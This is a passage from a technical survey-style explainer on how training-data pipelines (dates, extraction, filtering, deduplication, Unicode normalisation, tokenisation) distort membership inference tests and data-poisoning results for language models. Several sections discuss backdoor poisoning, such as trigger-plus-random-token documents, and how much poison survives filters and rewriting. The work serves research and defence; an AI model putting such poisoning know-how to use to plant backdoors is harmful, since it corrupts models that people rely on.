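| Temporal Wikipedia | Pages from before March 2020; pages created from August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
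| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020; papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023; papers from March 2023 | Found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | February 2023; March 2023 | Found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books added to the site before, or after, February 2019 | Found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

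Das and colleagues write that their methods beat every attack, but three of the margins are so small that they could be noise. The comparison also somewhat favours the classifiers, since they learned from labelled examples and an attack such as Min-K% Prob does not. The table still shows that a high score on these test sets is no evidence of memorisation, because a program that has no information about the model can score as well or better. It does not prove that the attacks were picking up dates.

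Matching publication dates may not be enough. In the Gutenberg set, the date that mattered was when the website produced the file. The set came from an earlier study by Meeus and colleagues, who had restricted both groups to books from 1850 to 1910. But volunteers had added the two groups to the website at different times, and the site's standard text had changed. For example, links to the web version of a book used to end in ".htm" and later ended in ".html". When Meeus and colleagues returned to the set and cut the first and last 10% of each book, their word classifier still had an AUC of 0.89.

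Duan and colleagues measured how much the dates affect a real attack, whereas the classifiers only show that a test set is unreliable. They used Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public text collection randomly split into training and test data. They changed only the non-member passages and kept the model, the attacks and the member passages the same. Their best attack against the largest model had an AUC of 0.579 when the non-members were Wikipedia passages from the Pile's test data, and 0.796 when they came from Wikipedia pages created from August 2023 onward.

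That attack compares the target model with a second, "reference" model to allow for passages that are difficult for any model. The reference model's training data included RedPajama, whose Wikipedia dump is from 2023, three years newer than the Pile's. Duan and colleagues suspect that the newer text helped the reference model predict the late pages, which made the target model's poor predictions stand out more. If they are right, an attack's score can depend on the snapshot dates of both corpora, which a paper leaves out if it names only the models.

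The date difference also distorts the choice of threshold. Duan and colleagues set thresholds at which their attacks wrongly flagged 10% of the late Wikipedia pages. At the same thresholds, the attacks wrongly flagged 23% to 35% of ordinary test passages from the Pile, which the model had not read either. A publisher who relied on such a test to prove that a company had used its articles would make false accusations more than twice as often as expected.

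### What later text has in common with the training data

To find the cause, Duan and colleagues calculated the share of each non-member passage's seven-word sequences that appear somewhere in the training data. A nine-word sentence contains three such sequences, so if only one of them occurs in the training data, the overlap is 33%. The average overlap was 39.3% for arXiv papers in the Pile's test data, 22.7% for those from August 2020, just after the Pile's cut-off, and 20.5% for those from June 2023.

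The Wikipedia comparison supports the same conclusion, with an overlap of 13.9% for the late pages. For the Pile's own Wikipedia test passages, the paper gives 32.5% in one place and 39.3% in another. The second number may be a copying error, since 39.3% is also the arXiv figure, but the conclusion holds with either number.

For arXiv, almost the whole drop in shared text occurs at the cut-off, and the next three years add only 2.2 percentage points. Language does not normally change that abruptly. One possible reason is that the test papers come from many years, so the training data includes later papers that reuse their wording, while the August 2020 papers have no later ones in the training data. Another is that the team rebuilt the arXiv pipeline, downloading papers through a different service from the one the Pile used and converting them to text themselves. They believe that this made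 no difference, but they report no check, such as running older papers through the new pipeline.

Overlap barely changed between the August 2020 and June 2023 papers, yet the AUC rose by 0.07, so overlap does not fully explain the AUC either. Duan and colleagues suggest that new topics, terms and dates explain the rise.

Still, overlap can produce a high score without any gap in dates. In another experiment, the team kept the Pile's random split but removed every non-member with an overlap above 20%. The AUC of the simplest attack, which uses only the model's average prediction error, rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 on medical papers from PubMed Central. Meeus and colleagues then ran their word classifier on the filtered medical papers and got 0.783, so the attack's apparent success again needed no information from the model.

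### The wrong snapshot can also hide a member

Mismatched dates can produce the opposite error. Suppose a developer trains a model on Ana's 1 June dump, and Ben tests for membership with his 20 June text. Ben's sentence about the café has one more word than Ana's, so it is unclear whether it counts as a member of the training data.

A slightly altered copy of a training passage is not a member by the usual definition, because that exact text was never in the training data. Someone worried about privacy or copyright would probably disagree. Duan and colleagues tested such cases by slightly altering known members. When they replaced a single token with a random one, the attack based on prediction error no longer flagged any of the passages, even at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members.

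A random token is a harsh test because it usually turns a sentence into nonsense and the model gives it a very low probability. A normal Wikipedia edit produces readable text. The team's other test, which replaced 5% of the tokens with ones of similar meaning, is closer to a normal edit. At the same threshold, the attack flagged 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia passages, and the attack with a reference model flagged 8.2%. Both attacks therefore flagged lightly edited training text less often than text the model had never read, for which the rate was 10%. Anyone who tests a Wikipedia article for membership should use the version from the dump on which the model was trained, if the developer has disclosed which dump that was.

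### Removing the difference in dates

The cleanest solution is to split the data at random before training, so that members and non-members come from the same period and pass through the same pipeline. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that their word classifier performed at about chance on the Pile's random split. They then tried eleven versions of published attacks on six parts of the Pile, using a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, and got AUCs from 0.47 to 0.54. Min-K%++, a later version of Shi and colleagues' attack, had reached 0.84 on WikiMIA but scored 0.51 on the Pile's Wikipedia passages. Those two scores came from different models, so dates may not explain the whole gap.

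Duan and colleagues got similar results with five attacks on models of up to 12 billion parameters. No AUC exceeded 0.6 except on code from GitHub. Code is so repetitive that an initial overlap check had removed most ordinary non-members and left mainly unusual files. Meeus and colleagues found that their word classifier could also tell these files from the members, with an AUC of 0.68.

Language models do memorise text. Pythia's developers trained it on most passages only about once, and Duan and colleagues found that attacks on another family of models became steadily more successful as the number of passes through the data rose from one to 14. Passages repeated within the training data are also easier to detect. In an earlier project, Meeus and colleagues inserted artificial passages into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and kept similar passages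 out as non-members, so the two groups did not differ in date. The attack that did best at 1,000 repetitions had an AUC of 0.54 for passages that appeared 10 times, 0.62 for 100 times and 0.70 for 1,000 times. These passages were deliberately unusual, and few real documents appear 1,000 times, so 0.70 is closer to a worst case than to a normal one.

The attacks in these tests also used fairly little compute. Some more powerful attacks require training many models with and without the target text, which Duan and colleagues considered too compute-intensive for large language models. Their near-chance results show that these attacks can detect little, but a stronger attack might detect more.

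Another response is to test a whole collection at once. Meeus and colleagues describe a method by Pratyush Maini and colleagues that combines the scores of many passages in a statistical test, which can make a weak signal useful. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.52 means that members score about 0.07 standard deviations higher on average. With 10,000 independent passages in each group, the standard error of that gap is about 0.014, a fifth of the gap itself.

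The same arithmetic makes a date difference matter more. If newer topics lower the non-members' scores by 0.07 standard deviations, the test will detect that gap as readily as one caused by membership. A collection-level test therefore needs members and non-members to be more closely matched than a test on single passages does. A publisher could achieve this by holding back a random sample of its articles, but it would have to do so before releasing the rest.

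When a random split is unavailable, researchers can choose texts from just before and just after the training cut-off. Meeus and colleagues applied this method to OpenLLaMA, an open model trained on RedPajama, with arXiv papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March as non-members. The word classifier's AUC was 0.53, down from 0.69 on their earlier arXiv set, and the attacks scored close to chance.

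Papers written only a month apart can still differ detectably. Das and colleagues found that March papers were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released on 14 March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a label in the template for a computer-vision conference with a deadline of 8 March. Using words that were more common in February, they identified 2.7% of the papers in the training data at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where guessing would identify 1%. This effect is small and would hardly matter for single papers. The method also works only if researchers know the true cut-off date and have plenty of text from around it. ArXiv receives more than 10,000 papers a month, but few publishers release crime novels in such numbers.

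Das and colleagues recommend a larger source of random splits, DataComp-LM, whose researchers drew random samples of web text from a much bigger pool and trained models on them. Text from the rest of the pool can serve as non-members. Most of the models were trained only on the part of their sample that passed a quality filter, so researchers must run the same version of the filter on the non-members. Otherwise, the two groups will have the same dates but different kinds of text, and a simple word classifier may again be able to tell them apart.

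## Extraction, filtering and deduplication: which text survives

Even if Ana and Ben use the same dump, they still have to turn it into plain text, discard what they don't want and remove copies. Any of these steps can delete a sentence that an attacker planted, or a paragraph whose membership in the training data somebody wants to test.

### Turning pages into text

A Wikipedia dump contains the code behind each article, including templates, which are short codes that Wikipedia's software replaces with text when it displays the page. Editors often use a template to show a distance in both kilometres and miles. An extraction tool that fills in templates would produce "the trail is 5 kilometres (3.1 miles) long", while one that deletes them would produce "the trail is long". Tools can also differ on footnotes, whose text sits inside the sentence they support. One tool removes the footnote,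 and another leaves it in the middle of the sentence, along with anything an attacker has hidden there.

An extractor has to infer which parts of a web page are the main text and which are menus, sidebars, cookie notices or comments. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools used to build the largest open corpora.

| Tool | How it picks text | What it does with a table | Corpora |
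|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's ready-made text files | Keeps more menus and other page furniture than the tools below | Not compared | C4, RedPajama, Dolma |
| jusText | Splits the page into blocks and judges each by its length, links and common words | Usually drops it | Nemotron-CC |
| trafilatura | Applies hand-written rules that try to keep lists, tables and comments | Converts it to Markdown but sometimes loses the contents of cells | RefinedWeb, FineWeb |
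| Resiliparse | Applies simpler, faster rules to the page's tags | Separates cells with spaces but sometimes merges columns | DCLM, Dolma 3 |

DataComp-LM (DCLM) helped establish the use of separate extractors. According to *AICC* (2025), DCLM's developers found that models trained on text from two such extractors beat those trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text by at least 2.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They chose Resiliparse because it was fast.

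To test how much the choice of extractor changes the corpus, Li and colleagues ran jusText, trafilatura and Resiliparse on the same pages and put each version through DCLM's filtering and deduplication. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one. In the middle-sized of their three experiments, the final corpus had 193 billion tokens with Resiliparse, 135 billion with trafilatura and 124 billion with jusText.

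The 61% measures disagreement after filtering, so it doesn't mean the tools extract completely different text. A small difference in the extracted text can push a page below a filter's cut-off. Deduplication can also keep a different copy of the same article in each version, though this probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. When Li and colleagues merged the three versions and removed near copies again, the total fell by only about 7%.

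The effect can be much larger for a single website. For 7.6% of sites with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor accounted for at least 80% of those pages. If an attacker had planted text on such a site, a replication with a different extractor might miss most of it.

These differences barely affected scores on standard benchmarks. Across three small training runs per extractor, models averaged 28.3 with Resiliparse and 28.6 with trafilatura, a gap well within the noise. But when Li and colleagues added pages with data tables to the training mix and tested the models on questions about Wikipedia tables, the scores were 11.9% with Resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. A security result that depends on a few passages is more like the table test, because the choice of extractor can determine whether those passages reach the training data at all.

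Whether text survives also depends on the rest of the page. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a crawler tarpit and increased the number of links on each page from five to 60. Survival under FineWeb's pipeline stayed at 91.9% because trafilatura discarded the links as navigation. Under their version of C4, which kept all the text on the page, survival fell from 49.2% to 28.6%.

Some newer extractors are language models. The one in *AICC* has 0.6 billion parameters and labels the parts of each page, so anyone repeating the extraction needs the same model weights and code.

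### Rules and quality scores

Many pipelines then filter the text with fixed rules. C4 removes lines that lack closing punctuation. FineWeb uses the Gopher rules, named after a DeepMind language model, which check, for example, the share of symbols and whether common words appear.

A small change in format can have opposite effects in different pipelines. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the paragraphs on their tarpit pages, survival fell from 91.9% to 0.3% in FineWeb but rose from 0.0% to 4.4% in DCLM. Removing common words such as "the" cut survival to 4.2% in FineWeb and made no difference in C4.

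Rules can also remove bad text for reasons unrelated to what makes it bad. Most of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines rejected failed one Gopher rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. Poison Fountain imitates technical documentation, and genuine documentation failed the rule even more often. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of the genuine documentation, a much smaller share than it kept of the poison.

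A quality classifier is a small model that scores how closely a page resembles text its developers consider good. DCLM keeps roughly the top 11% of pages. If someone recalculates the cut-off for a new crawl, whether a page survives depends on the other pages in the crawl, since adding many low-quality pages lowers the score needed to reach the top 11%. Dolma 3 also uses a different cut-off for each topic, so a second classifier has to identify the page's topic first.

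Testing a text against the classifier alone can be misleading. DCLM's classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl, but only about one Poison Fountain document out of 968 survived the complete pipeline.

Even a careful rebuild of a published pipeline may filter differently from the original. Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 documents from the released FineWeb corpus and ran them through their own version of its pipeline. The original pipeline had accepted all of them, but the rebuilt one kept only 84.8%. The difference could come from slightly different settings or from running the steps on text that had already been through them.

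### What filtering does to a poisoning rate

Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 poisoned documents into a crawl of 10 million, a rate of 0.01%. If filtering removes 60% of the clean documents and none of the poison, the rate rises to about 0.025%. If it also removes 90% of the poison, 100 poisoned documents remain among about 4 million, or 0.0025%. An author could truthfully report any of these three rates for the same attack.

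When poison is rare, the calculation simplifies to

rate after filtering ≈ rate before filtering × *s*ₚ / *s*꜀

where *s*ₚ is the share of poison that survives and *s*꜀ is the share of clean text that survives. Zhang and colleagues' measurements give both shares for Poison Fountain. C4 kept 50.8% of the poison and 15.3% of ordinary crawled pages, so it would more than triple the rate. FineWeb kept 13.0% and 8.7%, which would multiply the rate by 1.5. For DCLM the shares were 0.1% and 0.2%, but they represent so few surviving documents that the ratio is little better than a guess.

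The apparent concentration of poison in C4 and FineWeb depends on what counts as clean text. Only 28.1% of the crawled pages were in English, and these pipelines discard other languages. If every surviving page was English, C4 kept about 54% of the English pages and FineWeb about 31%. Measured against English pages alone, filtering would multiply the poisoning rate by about 0.9 in C4 and 0.4 in FineWeb. Readers therefore need to know whether an author calculated the rate before or after removing other languages.

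### Poison inserted before or after the filters

Souly and colleagues inserted their poisoned documents at random into their models' training data. Their figure of 250 is therefore the number that must survive the pipeline, and an attacker may have to plant more.

This doesn't weaken Souly and colleagues' finding that larger models need hardly any more poisoned documents, because that finding is about how models learn. They also argue that attacks become easier as training sets grow, because attackers have more places to plant text but need hardly any more documents. This argument also assumes that a planted document's chance of survival doesn't fall as developers collect more data. They list data filtering as a defence for future work to explore.

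"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" uses poisoned documents that each contain up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Deduplication would probably miss these documents because the random tokens are different in each, but a language filter or quality classifier could easily reject them.

Graf and colleagues tested similar poison against another cleaning step, in which a language model rewrites web text in better prose. Their version used random Unicode characters, and the attack survived rewriting in only 1.2% of 257 documents. At that rate, about 21,000 poisoned documents would have to reach the rewriting step for 250 to come out with the attack intact. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. If 250 were also enough to teach a model such a claim, which these experiments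 don't establish, an attacker would need to get only about 380 to the rewriting step.

Poison that resembles ordinary text may pass the filters about as often as clean text does. Zhang and colleagues found that the survival rates of three published sets of poison, containing film reviews, computer code and examples of harmful requests, were always within 6.4 percentage points of those of the clean versions. Equal survival keeps the poisoned share of the data the same, but the number of poisoned documents still falls. If a pipeline discards 90% of both kinds of text, 250 poisoned documents become 25, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100.

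Graf and colleagues also inserted poison after filtering when they tested its effect on models, and their results fit the view that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models of several sizes on data in which 0.001% of the tokens were poison, in this case text that favoured one company over a rival. Larger models trained on more text, so the largest received about 520,000 tokens of poison and the smallest about 26,000. The poison increased the largest model's preference for the favoured company by 11.2 percentage points and the smallest's by 3.0. After further training to follow instructions, these increases shrank to 2.3 and 1.8 points. Larger models may also learn more from the same text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of poison.

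### Removing exact and near copies

For exact deduplication, a program computes a hash of each document and deletes any document whose hash it has already seen. *Dripper* (2025) uses SHA-256, a standard hash. A single extra space changes the hash, so anyone repeating this step needs to know whether the program standardized spacing and capitalization first. They also need to know whether it compared documents, paragraphs or lines.

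Near deduplication also needs a measure of similarity, such as Jaccard similarity, which is the number of word sequences that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. A 100-word news story in which no word occurs twice contains 96 five-word sequences. If another newspaper changes three words that are far apart, 15 of those sequences change, so the versions share 81 sequences out of 111, a similarity of 0.73. If we compare single words instead, they share 97 out of 103, or 0.94. With a threshold of 0.8, comparing single words would remove one of the stories, but comparing five-word sequences would keep both.

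Comparing every pair in a huge corpus would take too long, so programs use a shortcut called MinHash. It turns each of a document's word sequences into a number and keeps the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with many hash functions, sorts the resulting values into groups called bands, and flags two documents as possible copies if they match on every value in at least one band. For two documents with similarity *s*, the probability of this is

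1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

where *b* is the number of bands and *r* is the number of values in each.

The two news stories have a similarity of 0.73. With 112 hash functions split into 14 bands of eight values, the program flags the pair 69% of the time. With seven bands of 16, it flags them only 4% of the time. To repeat the step, readers therefore need to know the band layout as well as the number of hash functions. They also need to know whether the program checks the true similarity of flagged pairs before it deletes anything.

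The order of steps can matter just as much. Suppose a paragraph appears on a clean page and on a page crowded with symbols, and the pages are similar enough to count as copies. If deduplication runs first and keeps the crowded page, a later filter may reject that page, and the paragraph is lost. If the filter runs first, the clean page survives.

| Step | What a reader needs to know | Example of a published setting |
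|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Tool, version and options; whether the crawler ran the page's scripts | Resiliparse with its main-content option on |
| Rules | Every rule and cut-off; any lists of blocked sites or words | At least two common English words on a page |
| Language filter | Model and minimum score | Probability of English above 0.65 |
| Quality classifier | Model and cut-off; the pages used to set the cut-off | Top 11% of pages |
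| Exact deduplication | Unit compared, any normalisation beforehand, and which copy stays | SHA-256 hash |
| Near deduplication | Length and type of sequence, number of hash functions, bands, threshold, and which copy stays | Five-token sequences, similarity of 0.80 |

Deduplication works best against attackers who reuse whole pages. Zhang and colleagues found 179 captures of one home-made tarpit in Common Crawl, but only 55 distinct documents among them. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, and all 14 of its captures were different. An attacker can also post the same comment on two articles without making the articles near copies, which is probably why document-level deduplication made no difference to Graf and colleagues' comments.

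### When a near copy makes a text look like a member

Ben's deduplication kept one of two nearly identical sentences. The deleted one might have come from a newspaper that now asks whether Ben's model trained on its article. The model did not train on that exact sentence, but it did train on almost the same words from another source.

*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares four situations, in which the training data contains the exact text, only a near copy, both, or neither. An ordinary membership test compares only the first and last of these, so it doesn't account for near copies.

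One experiment used 128 copies of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on news articles that included a random selection of the target articles. For 200 of the targets, the collection contained natural near copies, such as an agency story that several outlets had published, and another 100 targets had none. The attack, LiRA, estimates what scores to expect for each target from models trained with and without it.

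Liu and colleagues set the attack to wrongly flag 1% of non-members when no near copy was present. When the training data contained a near copy of an article but not the article itself, the attack flagged the article 99.7% of the time, or 61% with a single threshold for all articles instead of one for each. False alarms stayed at 1% to 2% for articles without near copies, so the near copies caused the errors.

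The overall error rate depends on how common near copies are. If a publisher submits only non-member articles, and 10% of them have a near copy in the training data, the attack would wrongly flag about 11% of the articles (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%), rather than the 1% the publisher would expect.

Ordinary deduplication did not prevent false alarms. Liu and colleagues removed near copies with a similarity of 0.80 or more and trained again, with the attack set to allow 5% false alarms. The attack still wrongly flagged about 99% of articles whose remaining near copies had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.80, and 92% of those with near copies at 0.50 to 0.70. For paraphrases that used different words, the error rate was only 10%, so shared wording seems to matter more than shared meaning.

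Training on the exact text can still be distinguished from training on near copies. In a second experiment, with GPT-2 models and Wikipedia passages, near copies raised the attack's false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 81%. But when Liu and colleagues set the threshold using models that had also trained on the near copies, the attack could again identify the exact passages almost perfectly. An outside auditor would find it difficult to set the threshold this way, because it requires knowing which near copies were in the training data.

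These models had been fine-tuned on fairly small collections, and the attack worked almost perfectly before near copies were introduced. Duan et al. and Meeus et al. found that attacks on pretrained models usually perform close to chance, so the 99.7% figure should not be applied to them. Even with a stronger attack on pretrained models, a positive result could mean only that the model had trained on text very similar to the text being tested.

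### How many copies it takes

Researchers have long treated deduplication as a privacy defence. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, cites two findings from 2022, that models memorise more of a text as the number of copies rises and that tests for memorised text perform near chance on sequences that appear only once. He then measured the effect in ordinary prose, using an index that counts how often an exact phrase occurs in the training data of the OLMo-2 and Pythia model families.

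His main members were 162 sentences from the middle of six novels. He made most of the non-members by replacing one word in a sentence and checking that the altered version never occurred in OLMo-2's indexed training data. A test based on prediction error had an AUC of 0.60. The AUC did not rise with the number of copies. It was 0.66 for sentences with one to nine copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99, and 0.57 for 100 to 999. It reached 0.83 for famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, but that test used only 12 lines and 10 altered versions.

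Even the 0.60 may have little to do with memorization. In more than 90% of pairs, the model predicted the original sentence better than its altered version, and the gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once or 100 times. Nik Khah concludes that the model was responding to the author's better choice of word.

He avoided this problem by giving the same sentence to both model families. One sentence from *Moby Dick*, for example, appeared about 100 times in OLMo-2's data and ten times in Pythia's. If copies matter, that sentence should be relatively easier for OLMo-2. Across 747 sentences, each compared only with others from the same book, the rank correlation was −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect correlation. The number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation. For the larger pair of models, the correlation was −0.07 and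 could have arisen by chance (p = 0.067).

The counts are also minimums, because a copy with curly quotation marks or a different line break does not match. A sentence with a count of one may therefore have many uncounted near copies, which could hide part of the effect. A different extraction tool could also change the counts without changing any words.

Meeus and colleagues planted artificial passages in CroissantLLM's training data and chose how many copies of each to include, so these passages are better evidence than sentences from novels that repetition itself makes a text easier to detect. But sentences from novels are closer to what an auditor would normally test, and for them the effect seems very small until a text has around a thousand copies.

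### Why deduplication may barely change an attack's score

Pythia's developers released each model in two versions, one trained on the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) used both versions to test deduplication as a defence, running eight attacks on models of three sizes with code from GitHub and posts from the discussion site Hacker News. Deduplication changed the AUC by 0.00 to 0.03, with the largest change for an attack that uses a reference model. The AUC of their own attack, which examines how the model relates the tokens in a passage to one another, changed by at most 0.02.

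Deduplication can greatly reduce memorisation of the most repeated passages yet barely change the AUC of a membership inference test, because the AUC averages over all the members in the test. For example, if 2% of members have thousands of copies and each has a 95% chance of scoring above a random non-member, while the rest have a 52% chance, the overall AUC is 0.529. If deduplication brings the repeated passages down to 52% as well, the AUC falls to 0.52, a change of less than 0.01. An attacker who wants a model to reproduce its training data may care mainly about that 2%.

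Nik Khah's results suggest the same. If an attack's score differs so little between one copy and several hundred, reducing ten copies to one should hardly affect it.

The choice of test passages may also have hidden an effect of deduplication. Most of the attacks scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on Hacker News, so their scores had little room to fall. On GitHub, AttenMIA scored 0.99 with or without deduplication. However, its GitHub passages come from Duan and colleagues' test set, where Meeus and colleagues' word classifier could partly separate members from non-members without using the model. AttenMIA learns from labelled examples of both groups, so it may have picked up some of the same differences in the text, which deduplicating the training data would not remove.

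Zaree and colleagues conclude that deduplication alone is not enough to protect against their attack, a fair conclusion for the passages they tested. A better test of whether deduplication protects repeated text would use only passages that had many copies in the original Pile and just one in the deduplicated version.

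## Normalisation and tokenisation: what the model counts and reads

After deduplication, Ana has two copies of the café sentence and Ben has one. In each of their programs, normalisation then determines which characters count as the same, and tokenisation determines where each token begins and ends. These steps rarely delete a document, but they change what the model reads and every per-token measurement.

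### One letter, several encodings

Unicode represents text as numbers called code points. It can write "é" as a single code point or as a plain "e" followed by a code point that adds the accent. The two look identical on screen, but a program that compares code points finds no match, so a search of the training data for "café" can miss every copy that uses the other encoding.

Unicode defines four normalisation forms to deal with this. NFC joins letters and accents into single code points where possible, and NFD splits them. NFKC and NFKD do the same, but also replace characters that Unicode defines as variants, such as the full-width letters used in East Asian typesetting, with their plainer equivalents.

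| Character | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as one code point | é | e + accent | é | e + accent |
| Full-width Ａ | unchanged | unchanged | A | A |
| The ² in 10² | unchanged | unchanged | 2 | 2 |
| Curly apostrophe | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Cyrillic а | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Zero-width space | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

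NFKC and NFKD can change the meaning of a text, for example by turning 10² into 102. The last two rows matter more in security. The Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" and the zero-width space is invisible, so attackers use both to disguise words. An author who writes only "we applied Unicode normalisation" may have left both in the text.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, lists the steps of a fuller pipeline. The pipeline first uses a table to replace Cyrillic, Greek and other lookalikes with Latin letters. It then converts curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions to plain characters, applies NFKD, deletes the accents and recombines the rest with NFC. Finally, it deletes invisible formatting characters and reduces each run of spaces to one.

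Even this description leaves it unclear whether the text is lowercased. None of the five listed steps does this, but one of the paper's examples shows a sentence in mixed capitals coming out in lowercase, and elsewhere the paper mentions six steps. The team's released code should settle this, but someone working from the paper alone would have to guess.

Lowercasing can also leave two spellings of the same word unmatched. It turns the German "Straße" into "straße" and "STRASSE" into "strasse", while case folding, a stricter operation, turns both into "strasse". Collapsing spaces does little harm to a news story but ruins Python code, where indentation has meaning. Converting curly quotes and long dashes to plain ones removes punctuation habits that could help identify an author.

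Authors may normalise text without knowing it. The tokeniser for "uncased" BERT lowercases text and strips accents, so a script with no normalisation step can still turn "WHO" into "who".

### How a tokeniser learns its vocabulary

Subword tokenisers keep common words whole and split rare ones into fragments. One of the most common methods, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

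Suppose the whole training text consists of "old" five times, "cold" three times and "cool" twice. The dots below mark the boundaries between symbols.

| Stage | old (5) | cold (3) | cool (2) | Most frequent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | o · l · d | c · o · l · d | c · o · o · l | o + l, 10 times |
| After one merge | ol · d | c · ol · d | c · o · ol | ol + d, 8 times |
| After two merges | old | c · old | c · o · ol | c + old, 3 times |
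| After three merges | old | cold | c · o · ol | training stops here |

The tokeniser splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. "Cold" becomes one token, but "clod", which has the same letters, becomes four.

The merges depend on the training text. If "cool" had appeared six times, the first two merges would have been the same, but in the third round "c + o" and "o + ol" would have tied at six, ahead of "c + old". The program's tie-breaking rule would then have decided the merge, and "cold" would have remained two tokens. A tokeniser therefore depends on the snapshot and filters behind its training text, and its vocabulary can reveal something about that text, as a later section explains.

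Many BPE tokenisers start from bytes instead of characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter or a single-code-point "é" takes two, and a zero-width space takes three. These tokenisers can represent any character, but they break unusual text into many short pieces. Other subword methods have a similar weakness. Mady and colleagues found that lookalike letters increased the number of tokens 3.4-fold with BERT's tokeniser, 4.0-fold with RoBERTa's and 4.1-fold with DeBERTa's.

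The next table shows Ben's sentence under three tokenisers. The subword vocabulary is invented, but its behaviour is typical.

| Tokeniser | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Splits at spaces | WHO · staff · re-opened · the · old · café. | 6 |
| Splits at spaces and punctuation, and keeps the punctuation | WHO · staff · re · - · opened · the · old · café · . | 9 |
| Subword | W · HO · staff · re · - · open · ed · the · old · ca · f · é · . | 13 |

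A tokeniser that read single bytes would count 34.

These differences also affect earlier stages of the pipeline, because some deduplication programs compare sequences of five tokens. Ana's version of the sentence lacks the word "old". With the first tokeniser, the two versions share no five-token sequences, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. With the second they share two sequences out of seven (0.29), and with the third they share four out of 13 (0.31). In a long document, the choice of tokeniser would usually change the similarity much less, but it could still move a borderline pair across the threshold.

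### What happens when the number of tokens changes

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is larger for less likely tokens, and adding up these values gives the text's total negative log-likelihood, in units called nats. Then

perplexity = exp(total negative log-likelihood / number of tokens)

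Suppose a text has a total negative log-likelihood of 120 nats. If the tokeniser splits it into 30 tokens, the average is 4 nats per token and the perplexity is about 54.6. If another tokeniser splits it into 40 tokens with the same total, the average is 3 and the perplexity is about 20.1. A filter that discards texts with a perplexity above 40 would reject the 30-token version and keep the 40-token version. The decision changes between 32 and 33 tokens.

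This example holds the total fixed, but a different tokeniser normally comes with a different model, which would also change the total, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. Dividing by the number of bytes removes the dependence on the token count. If the text is 150 bytes long, 120 nats is 0.8 nats per byte with either tokeniser. The choice matters in security because some pipelines filter web pages by perplexity, and researchers have also tried using perplexity to defend against the word-embedding attack in the next section.

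The tokeniser also affects tests of training-data extraction. A common test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and counts a success if the next 50 tokens it generates match the original exactly. Fifty tokens cover about 38 words if the tokeniser averages 1.3 tokens per word, but only about 29 if it averages 1.7, which is plausible for technical text or for a language the tokeniser handles badly.

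Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting each word right. It would complete 38 words without a mistake 68% of the time and 29 words 75% of the time. The second test is easier in that it requires fewer words, but its prompt is also shorter, which gives the model less context. We therefore can't say in advance which tokeniser will produce the higher rate, but the test is not quite the same for two models with different tokenisers.

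If the prompt is measured in characters instead, it may end in the middle of a word. If "cold" is cut to "col", the small BPE tokeniser above will produce "c" and "ol". During training, the model always received "cold" as a single token, so it never learned to continue "c" and "ol" with "d". It may therefore fail the test on a passage it has memorised.

A change of tokeniser can be harmless for membership inference. The simplest attack averages the negative log-likelihood over a passage's tokens and treats a low average as a sign of membership. If a new tokeniser produced a third more tokens for every passage, and each passage's total negative log-likelihood stayed the same, every average would fall by a quarter. The ranking of the passages and the AUC would not change, but anyone using a fixed threshold would have to lower it by a quarter too.

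The AUC changes when the tokeniser splits some passages more finely than others. Suppose passage X has a total loss of 120 nats and passage Y has 105. One tokeniser splits X into 40 tokens and Y into 30, giving averages of 3.0 and 3.5 nats per token, so X looks more like a member. Another splits X into 32 tokens, perhaps because its vocabulary includes the foreign names in X, and leaves Y at 30. The averages become 3.75 and 3.5, so Y looks more like a member.

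Min-K% Prob, the attack that uses only a passage's least likely tokens, may be even more sensitive. The lowest 20% of a 30-token passage is six tokens. A rare name that splits into four unlikely fragments can supply four of those six, and so most of the score, whereas the same name as a single token can supply only one.

### Truncation and prompt templates

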